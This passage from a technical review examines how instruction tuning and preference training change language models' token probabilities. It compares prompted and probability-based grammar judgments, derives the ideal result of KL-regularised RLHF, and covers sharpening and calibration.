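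Tuning barely changed the probability score. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size in both base and tuned models, and it overtook the probability score at a smaller size in the tuned ones. Mistral's forced choice showed the same crossover, but here it appears across many model families and with the right format. This comparison is less favourable to probabilities than Kauf and colleagues' was, because the questions test facts and the statements often share most of their words. For most models, the best and second-best statements had almost equal scores, so a slight difference in phrasing could decide which scored higher.

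## Large models before and after tuning: judging grammar

On plausibility, the tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral's answers were more accurate than its probabilities with only one of four prompts. The choice of prompt matters just as much when larger models judge grammar. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compares nine ways of scoring minimal pairs on base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3 (70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2 (57 billion) and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. The English tests use the 67,000 pairs of *BLiMP*. The Chinese tests use 16,000 pairs from a similar collection and replace Mixtral, which was not trained specifically for Chinese, with the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5.

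### Four ways to score a pair

Most of the nine methods are variants of four. The plain score, which Hu and Levy used, is the log probability of the bare sentence.

The template score puts a fixed line in front of each sentence, such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and takes the log probability of the whole string. If *T* is the template and *s* the sentence, then

$$\log P(T, s) = \log P(T) + \log P(s \mid T)$$

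The first term is the same for both sentences in a pair, so the comparison depends only on how likely each sentence is after the template. The model receives no question, so this is still probability-based evaluation.

In A/B prompting, a model must choose between two sentences by answering "A" or "B". Ide and colleagues randomized the order of the sentences but did not ask each question in both orders, so a model's preference for one letter does not cancel out.

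The yes/no score comes from a prompt that shows one sentence and asks whether it is grammatically acceptable. The researchers read the probabilities of the two possible replies and compute

$$P_{\text{yes}}(s) = \frac{P(\text{"Yes"} \mid s)}{P(\text{"Yes"} \mid s) + P(\text{"No"} \mid s)}$$

A pair counts as correct if the odds of "Yes" over "No" are higher for the good sentence, even if the model would say "Yes" to both. Pasternak's rule for yes/no prompts looks different but always gives the same result, because it is equivalent to this comparison.

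For the template and prompted methods, Ide and colleagues wrote five wordings and averaged the results. They put the prompts for tuned models in each model's chat format.

### The gap under two prompts

The table gives the English accuracies. Each gap is the plain score minus a prompted score.

| Model | Plain | Template | A/B | Yes/no | Gap with A/B | Gap with yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
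| Llama-3, base | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% | +2.2 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3, tuned | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% | −4.8 | −11.8 |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% | +6.0 | −1.6 |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% | −0.4 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% | −2.8 | −7.1 |

With the yes/no score, tuning seems to affect each family differently. Llama-3's gap changes by 17.8 points, because tuning raised its yes/no score by 15.3 points and lowered its plain score by 2.5. Mixtral's gap hardly changes. Qwen2's moves slightly back toward probabilities, because tuning lowered its yes/no score by 2.2 points and its plain score by only 0.7.

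With A/B prompting, tuning shifts the gap in favor of prompting for all three models, by 7.0 points for Llama-3, 4.2 for Mixtral and 2.4 for Qwen2. For Mixtral, the measured effect of tuning on the gap is therefore about 4 points or nothing, depending on the prompting question.

Letter preferences may explain some of this difference. Base Mixtral answered "A" 70.1% of the time, although "A" was right in only about half the pairs. If "A" is right in 50% of pairs, at least 20.1% of the model's answers must be wrong, so it could not score above 79.9% even with perfect knowledge of grammar. It scored 76.5%. After tuning, it answered "A" 45.9% of the time, which raises the limit to 95.9%. Some of its gain with A/B prompting may therefore come from losing its bias toward "A", which does not affect the yes/no score.

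Accuracy varied more with wording in base Llama-3 than in the tuned model, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 0.3 points across the five yes/no wordings. Even with its best wording, the base model reached only 77.8%, below its plain score, so the crossover in Llama-3 does not depend on averaging in bad prompts. Mixtral's yes/no score rose from 85.6% to 87.5% after tuning when each version used its best wording, a gain that does not show in the average across wordings.

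Changing the probability score can also reverse a conclusion. If the template score replaces the plain one, Qwen2's gap against yes/no goes from −5.1 to −6.7, so tuning now favours prompting. The template score beat the plain score in every model and both languages.

### Chinese, and errors that differ

The Chinese results are less favourable to prompting. Tuning changed the gap with the yes/no score from +6.9 to +3.5 for Llama-3, from +8.6 to +3.6 for Yi, and from −1.8 to +1.5 for Qwen2. It raised Llama-3's yes/no score by 15.3 points in English but only 0.6 in Chinese, so what the model learned from tuning about answering such questions mostly did not carry over to Chinese.

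Dividing each log probability by the number of tokens lowered the plain score by less than 3 points in English but by 9 to 11 in Chinese. With that adjustment, base Qwen2's plain score in Chinese would be 12.7 points below its yes/no score instead of 1.8.

The template and yes/no scores also get different pairs wrong. In English, the yes/no score did better on subject–verb agreement, and the template score did better on ellipsis and on quantifiers such as "at most". Ide and colleagues combined the two by majority vote over five predictions. In base Llama-3, five template predictions gave 85.1% accuracy and five yes/no predictions gave 76.0%. Replacing two of the template votes with yes/no votes raised accuracy to 86.1%, which is possible only if the yes/no score is right on some pairs that the template score gets wrong.

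The best mixture, for base Qwen2, reached 90.2% accuracy. Ide and colleagues compare this with a human accuracy of 88.6%, but *BLiMP* also reports that pooled human judgments match 96.4% of its labels, well above the accuracy of any model in the comparison.

Both methods did poorly on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, as the plausibility scores did in the example of the nanny and the boy. Average accuracy across models and methods was 71.6% on those pairs and 87.9% on the others. People were also less accurate on those pairs, but by a smaller margin, 83.1% against 89.7%.

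### Size barely moves the plain score

Ide and colleagues tested one size per model family. White and Arase (*FreqBLiMP*, 2026) tested small and large versions and also checked whether good scores depend on familiar words. They rebuilt all 67 types of English contrast at three levels of word rarity, with 1,000 pairs per type at each level. Words at the most frequent level appear roughly 3 to 300 times in a million words of text, and those at the rarest level appear once in 6 to 60 million. One pair at the rarest level is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman". A model should pick the first, because "loll" takes no object and so cannot be passive.

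The next table averages the accuracies over the three levels. The gap is again the plain score minus the yes/no score.

| Model | Plain | Template | Yes/no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% | −8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% | −3.8 |
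| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% | −12.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% | +24.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% | −29.4 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% | +5.1 |

Size made almost no difference to the plain scores of the base models. On the frequent-word pairs, Llama-3.1 scored 75.7% with 8 billion parameters and 75.9% with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 fell from 78.1% to 77.3% with a tenfold increase in size, and Gemma 4 rose from 78.3% to 78.6% between the small E4B version and the 31-billion-parameter one. The yes/no scores rose with size in all three families.

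Prompting therefore catches up with the plain score in larger models, as Hu and Frank predicted, but then overtakes it. Extra demands in the prompt cannot explain prompting's 9-point lead, so the plain score seems to have some disadvantage of its own.

An example from Ide and colleagues suggests that this handicap comes from correct sentences that hardly anyone would write. In one type of contrast, the correct sentence is "All convertibles weren't there existing", which is grammatical only in a technical sense, and the incorrect one is "There weren't all convertibles existing". On the frequent-word pairs of this type, White and Arase's base models scored the correct sentence higher only 35.9% of the time by plain score but 74.4% of the time by yes/no score. A larger model estimates better what people write, but that shouldn't lead it to score a sentence people would never write above the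 alternative.

The flat scores apply to English, and these models were trained on enormous amounts of it. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested subject–verb agreement in 101 languages by plain score. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3's average from 86.9% to 90.2%, but its English score fell slightly, from 99.4% to 99.0%. Small models each trained on a single language did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 39 of 70 languages, so exposure to the language seems to matter more than size. In Urdu, *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) found that base Gemma 3 improved from 86.7% at 1 billion parameters to 92.7% at 12 billion, then levelled off at 92.4% at 27 billion.

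### Rare words, and where yes/no scoring fails

Rare words change the probabilities far more than they change the accuracy. From the most to the least frequent words, the log probability of the correct sentences in White and Arase's test fell by 2.58 per word, which makes each word about 13 times less likely. Plain accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on average between the frequent and rarest sets. The rare words appear in both sentences of a pair, so most of the penalty cancels. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair are strongly correlated.

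Yes/no scoring is less dependable. Gemma 4 E4B scored 52.9% overall and 49.4% on the rarest words with this method, although its plain score of 77.3% was as good as the larger Gemma's. It gave good and bad sentences nearly the same P(yes), with an average difference of 0.01 or less. Mistral-7B also did worse on yes/no scoring than on plain scoring, in line with the poor prompted results of most 7-billion-parameter base models.

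The yes/no score also fell more steeply as words became rarer. For verbs that can or cannot drop their object, as in "Shysters thieve" against "Shysters chasten", it fell from 87.0% on frequent words to 72.6% on the rarest. The plain score fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%, but it was already low. White and Arase attribute the drop in the yes/no score to missing knowledge about particular verbs, which the plain score does not reveal.

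Unclear test items account for part of the decline. Three native speakers judged a sample of the types on which models declined. When they could decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time on frequent words and 87.7% on the rarest, but they could not decide on about a third of the rarest pairs. When White and Arase kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on those types shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

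### What tuning did to the largest models

After tuning, all three large models did better by yes/no score, and the gap moved further toward prompting in each. The size of the change varies enormously. Gemma 4's gap moved by 25.7 points:

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = (58.9 - 77.4) - (88.3 - 81.1) = -18.5 - 7.2 = -25.7$$

Most of this is a large drop in the plain score, which is now only about 9 points above guessing. The same model has the best yes/no score in the test. Qwen2.5 lost 1.4 points on the plain score and gained 1.3 on the yes/no score. Llama-3.1's average plain score rose from 75.3% to 76.4% in White and Arase's results, although they write that tuning consistently lowers it. The score fell 0.6 points on frequent words and rose on the two sets of rarer words.

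The effect of tuning depends on model size. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 73.9% by plain score and 78.7% by yes/no. The base version scored 77.9% and 81.7%, so tuning seems to have hurt the small model on both measures.

Llama's results here also differ from those of Ide and colleagues, who found that tuning moved Llama-3's gap from +6.0 to −11.8. Llama-3.1's gap was already −7.4 before tuning and moved only to −8.7. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different sentences, and Ide and colleagues compressed their models to save memory. Differences in scoring may also contribute. A base model that continues the text "Answer:" often produces " Yes" with a leading space, which is a different token from "Yes". White and Arase added up the probabilities of several such variants, while Ide and colleagues describe only the probability of the word itself. If they missed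 the variants, base Llama-3's 73.6% is too low, and some of the change from +6.0 to −11.8 comes from the scoring.

Other tests confirm that the loss in plain accuracy depends heavily on the developer and the size of the model. In a regression over 42 base and tuned models, Jumelet and colleagues found that tuning lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost only 0.9 points, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 4.4. In Urdu, Adeeba and colleagues found that the loss from tuning Gemma 3 shrank as the model grew:

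| Gemma 3 size | Base | Tuned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| 4 billion | 88.1% | 78.9% | 9.2 |
| 12 billion | 92.7% | 85.9% | 6.8 |
| 27 billion | 92.4% | 86.8% | 5.6 |

Gemma 4's 18.5-point loss in English breaks this pattern, so large models can also collapse this way. Gemma is not always the worst affected, since the smallest Llama lost far more than the smallest Gemma in the Ukrainian study.

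### Lost knowledge or a different measure

A lower plain score after tuning could mean that the model has lost some of its knowledge of grammar, or that it still has the knowledge but the probability of a bare sentence now depends more on other things. White and Arase favour the second explanation, suggesting that in a tuned model this probability may reflect preferences learned in training and the expected format of a conversation rather than how acceptable the sentence is.

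The yes/no results support the view that tuning did not erase Gemma 4's grammatical knowledge. After tuning, its accuracy on these questions rose to 88.3%, higher than the base model's accuracy with any of the three methods.

The sizes of the margins support the same conclusion. On the rarest words, the grammatical sentence's log probability was higher than the ungrammatical one's by an average of 2.62 in base Gemma 4 and 2.58 in the tuned model, yet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 58.3%. The margins must therefore have become far more spread out. If they were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be a little under 4 before tuning and about 12 after it. Something unrelated to grammar now raises or lowers the log probabilities of individual sentences by large amounts. The assumption of a normal distribution is crude, and on frequent words the average margin did fall, from 2.86 to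 1.95, so the preference for grammatical sentences may also have weakened somewhat.

The template results are a more direct test, because the template introduces the sentence as an example of good grammar. If the knowledge is present but the bare sentence does not bring it out, the template should recover some of the loss. It raised accuracy by 7.3 points in tuned Gemma 4, against 2.6 in the base model. Ide and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in Llama-3, where tuning lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the plain score and by 0.9 with the template.

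With the template, tuned Gemma 4 was still 13.8 points behind its base version, so the template recovered only about a quarter of the 18.5-point loss. Qwen2 lost 3.8 points from tuning with the template, compared with 0.7 without it. The template helped the tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1 about equally, by 4.7 and 4.6 points, which suggests that it mostly corrects a weakness that the plain score already has before tuning.

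Researchers can also look for grammatical knowledge inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only the model's internal states. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained probes on base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in English, Chinese and German. Tuning did not significantly change what the probes could recover, but it significantly improved prompted answers about grammar. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompts 56.1%. A probe shows only that the information is present, and a classifier trained on labelled pairs may find distinctions that the model never uses. Still, this is good evidence that tuning does not erase grammatical knowledge, at least in models of that size.

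Probes of base models add that internal knowledge of grammar and string probability are partly separate to begin with. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the simplest possible probe. They averaged the internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, θ. For sentences with internal states *x*, a pair counts as correct if

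$$\theta \cdot x_{\text{good}} > \theta \cdot x_{\text{bad}}$$

They fitted the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on *BLiMP*. Across 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than string probability to 6.9 points better, and its relative performance improved with model size. The plain score's failure to improve with size may therefore be due more to the score itself than to what larger models learn.

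Li and Kim also checked that the probe was not just detecting probability. They refitted it on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, which should mislead a probe that relies on probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a probe trained on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe was better than string probability at judging grammar but worse at judging plausibility, and its scores correlated only weakly with string probability. The researchers left out tuned models because tuning changes next-token probabilities in ways that would confuse the comparison. So neither study shows how well probes would work on a model like tuned Gemma 4.

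It is less clear what the plain score measures after tuning. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared which kinds of text base and tuned models predict well. Tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B predicted text much worse overall but did better on conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. That fits White and Arase's suggestion that tuning shifts models' predictions toward dialogue. However, format does not seem to fully explain the lower scores, since Jumelet and colleagues put the test sentences into several chat formats for tuned Gemma 3 and saw no improvement.

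## What tuning does to the token probabilities

Tuning cut Gemma 4's plain grammar score by 18.5 points but changed Llama-3.1's by only about one point. Part of the reason may be the objective of preference training. In the ideal case, this training has an exact solution, showing how much a reward changes one string's probability relative to another's.

### The ideal result of preference training

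Developers want responses that earn a high reward, but they don't want the model to drift too far from where it started. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a penalty, as Lambert notes. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from the previous stage. For a prompt *x* and possible responses *y*, training maximizes

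$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y P(y \mid x) \ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any response can gain probability only at the expense of others. At the maximum, no such transfer can help, which means that for every response

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c$$

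where *c* is the same for all responses. Solving for the probability gives the result that Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, take as their starting point:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The factor *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, builds its method on this link between a model and a reward function, so the formula describes the ideal result of both DPO and RLHF.

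For two responses to the same prompt, *Z(x)* cancels, and the difference in log probability is

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \ln \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

Suppose that before preference training the right sentence's log probability is 1.0 nat (a natural-log unit) higher than the wrong one's, which makes it 2.7 times as likely. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that the reward model scores the wrong sentence 0.15 higher, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. Training then shifts the margin by −0.15/0.1 = −1.5 nats, from +1.0 to −0.5, which makes the wrong sentence 1.6 times as likely as the right one. At this β, any reward advantage above 0.1 for the wrong sentence reverses the order. If β were 1, the same difference in reward would leave the right sentence 0.85 nats ahead.

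Tuning can also shift probabilities toward correct answers. If a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the log probability of every correct answer rises by 1/β nats relative to every wrong one. Under the formula, probabilities move toward whatever the reward favours, so tuning doesn't necessarily make them less accurate. This fits Li's finding that tuned Qwen2.5 models rank preferred replies higher more often than their base versions do.

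### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes a finished optimization, but real training stops earlier, and a network cannot adjust the probabilities for one prompt without affecting those for others. The formula also starts from the reference model, which has usually already been instruction-tuned, so any shift from that tuning is in addition to the one the formula describes.

According to Matrenok and colleagues, some recent methods for training on checkable tasks leave out the penalty. With β at zero, the formula no longer applies, and the best policy puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) warns that this can lead to mode collapse, in which the model produces almost no other response.

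Some developers train in several rounds, replacing the reference model with the current model after each one, which makes the shift larger. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* such rounds have the same ideal result as one round with a penalty of β/*k*. In the example above, a reward difference of 0.05 would shift the margin by 0.5 nats in one round, which is not enough to reverse it. Three rounds would shift it by 1.5 nats and reverse it.

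Finally, the strings in the formula are responses to a prompt, while a sentence from a grammar test, scored on its own, has no prompt.

### Sharpening

Training can also exaggerate preferences the model already has. Matrenok and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce easily. Sharpening raises the chance of success on a single try but often reduces the number of problems the model can solve when given many tries.

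The formula gives a simple case. If the reward for a response is its own log probability under the reference model, then

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 30%, and β is 0.5. The exponent is then 3, and the probabilities become 93% and 7%. The model still prefers "1", so its accuracy doesn't change. But if answers like this one were right 70% of the time before tuning, they still are, and the model now gives them a probability of 93%.

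Sharpening can change which of two longer strings is more probable if it acts on one token at a time, as lowering the sampling temperature does. Suppose a model has only two options for each token. One string has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, and the other has 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. Squaring each probability and rescaling gives 0.69 × 0.50 = 0.35 for the first string and 0.31 × 0.99 = 0.30 for the second. The order has reversed, although no reward favoured either string. Sharpening could therefore change some results on minimal pairs, mainly where the two sentences have similar probabilities.

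### Bare sentences fall outside the training loss

Developers usually compute the instruction-tuning loss only on the response tokens, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict its tokens. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects token probabilities. They measured the average log probability per token that Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B assigned to prompts and responses from an instruction-tuning dataset, before and after tuning on that dataset.

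The base models already gave prompts lower probabilities than the responses that followed them. After ordinary instruction tuning, response probabilities stayed about the same in Gemma and Llama, while prompt probabilities fell in all three models. Chatterjee and colleagues also trained models with a loss that gives some weight to prompt tokens. In the best-performing Gemma and Llama versions, prompts became about as likely as responses. The best Mistral version gave prompt tokens no weight, and its prompt probabilities hardly changed.

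A bare test sentence is more like a prompt than a response, because nothing comes before it. The KL penalty in preference training doesn't constrain its probability either, because developers compute that penalty on responses the model generates. So neither stage keeps the probabilities of bare sentences at their pretrained values, and they can drift when tuning changes the weights for other reasons. This could explain why the plain grammar score collapsed in one large model but not in another. The evidence is indirect, though, because Chatterjee and colleagues measured average probabilities of prompts, not the differences between paired sentences.

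### Choosing a random number

A request for a random number has no correct answer, so an ideal model would spread its probability evenly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari computed the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, the result for "1" would include the probability of "17", because both begin with the same digit.

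For tuned models, Ansari prefilled the reply with "Answer: " and the model continued from there. Base models continued a list of two worked examples. The table shows the distance from an even spread over the numbers 1 to 30, from 0 (perfectly even) to 0.967 (the most uneven possible).

| Model | Base | Tuned | Favourite number, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 → 17 |
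| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 → 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 → 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 → 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 → 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 → 17 |

Tuned Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, while the base model gave it slightly less than a uniform distribution would.

Pure sharpening would have kept each model's most probable number the same, but that number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. This is weak evidence where the base model's probabilities were nearly even, because its top number led by very little. Qwen3-1.7B is a clearer case. Its base version gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times its even share, while its tuned version almost never chose 17 and gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Tuning also changed the probabilities of whole classes of numbers. At the median, base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than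 their even share, while tuned models gave them 6% of that share. Sharpening cannot reduce a probability slightly above the even share to one so far below it, so tuning must also have shifted probability between options.

The two versions of each model received different prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Sampling settings don't explain the concentration, because it was present before any truncation of unlikely tokens. A token probability of nearly 1 for "17" therefore shows how reliably the model will write 17. It doesn't measure confidence that 17 is right, because there is no right answer.

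### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares token probabilities with stated answers more directly. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and repeated the request 200 times. It answered A every time, and B every time when they swapped the percentages. But when they asked it to state the distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

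At the answer position, a 70/30 split requires a log-probability margin of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats between the two options, but GPT-4o's margin was 14.75 nats. A sampling temperature of about 17 would restore the split, but the interface allows at most 2. GPT-4o ranked the options correctly in both versions of the request, and only the size of the margin was wrong, as sharpening predicts.

Across five target distributions, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call. Rewording the request in six ways or adding worked examples barely helped. Asking for a list of 20 sample answers, or for the probabilities as numbers, reduced the distance to 0.03.

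In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tuned versions were further from the targets than base versions: 0.34 against 0.19 for Llama-3.1, 0.45 against 0.20 for Mistral, and 0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5. Extra training without instructions did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was 0.168 from the targets after developers trained it on trillions more tokens.

A more careful test varies the amount of tuning. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for those of the tuned one, the researchers built a series of models with weights

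$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the released tuned model, and α = 1.25 gives a model with 25% more tuning than the developers applied. All versions received the same prompt, written in a style that suits base models, so differences in prompting cannot explain the results.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
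|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: distance from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: probability of top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |
| OLMo-2-7B: distance from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2-7B: probability of top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |

The steady rise is good evidence that the weight changes themselves concentrate the probabilities. The effect appears in OLMo-2 even though its rows cover only instruction tuning.

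By contrast, tuned models could still describe a distribution. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could already produce lists of 20 answers that came within 0.17 of every target, and the tuned version came within 0.10. This test required little knowledge because the prompt contained the target. A test on 100 survey questions is harder because the model has to know what Americans answered. GPT-4o's single description of the answers was 0.22 from the real survey results. When it answered as 100 different people, one per call, its pooled answers were 0.46 away. In this kind of task, a tuned model's description of a distribution is a better guide than the probabilities from which it picks a single answer.

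### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in each bin:

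$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\, \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

A value of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten points on average.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence that tuning harms calibration. The pretrained GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after RLHF.

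Pretraining favors calibration because miscalibration raises the loss. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696 nats, and assigning 60% would lower it to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining removes such easily avoided loss, as long as the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Tuning on rewards provides no such correction, since it multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, a factor that doesn't depend on how often the answer is right.

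Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open questions, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version with only instruction tuning was also fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated.

Other results suggest that instruction tuning also harms calibration. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that OLMo-2 was less well calibrated after every kind of post-training they examined. The two findings are compatible because the theory predicts calibration only on text like the training data, and trivia questions may be unlike the examples in an instruction-tuning set.

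*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format. It uses the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the calibration error.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base → tuned with chat format |
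|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

With instruction tuning and the chat format, accuracy rose in every model but calibration got worse. Most of the decline in calibration came from the tuning, and the chat format added a little. The decline in the larger model of each family was about half that in the smaller one, or less, but even Llama 3.1 70B's calibration error nearly doubled.

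The chat format can matter much more on questions that require a written answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
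| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts support this only for Mistral, and barely. With the plain prompt, the tuned models showed 51% of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3 and 15% for Llama-3. The rest appeared only with the chat format.

By contrast, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than base ones at every size and on all three measures of confidence. Huang and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both found large losses of calibration in Qwen3 after tuning, so the result probably depends on the questions or on how confidence is measured.

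If tuning only sharpened the probabilities, a single temperature would be enough to undo it. Tan and colleagues included this correction in their comparison, fitting the temperature to labelled answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with written answers, it cut the error of tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.023 and that of OLMo-2-7B from 0.212 to 0.029. On MMLU, it helped much less for two of the three models: the error fell from 0.257 to 0.226 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.247 to 0.171 for OLMo-2-7B. For these two, tuning seems to have changed the probabilities of multiple-choice answers in a way that no single temperature can reverse.

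Tan and colleagues got better results by passing the tuned model's answers to its base version and using the probabilities it gave them. On MMLU, the error fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 for all three models, but it remained above 0.2 on two of the four sets of open questions. The base model is therefore a useful check, but it does not fully fix the problem.

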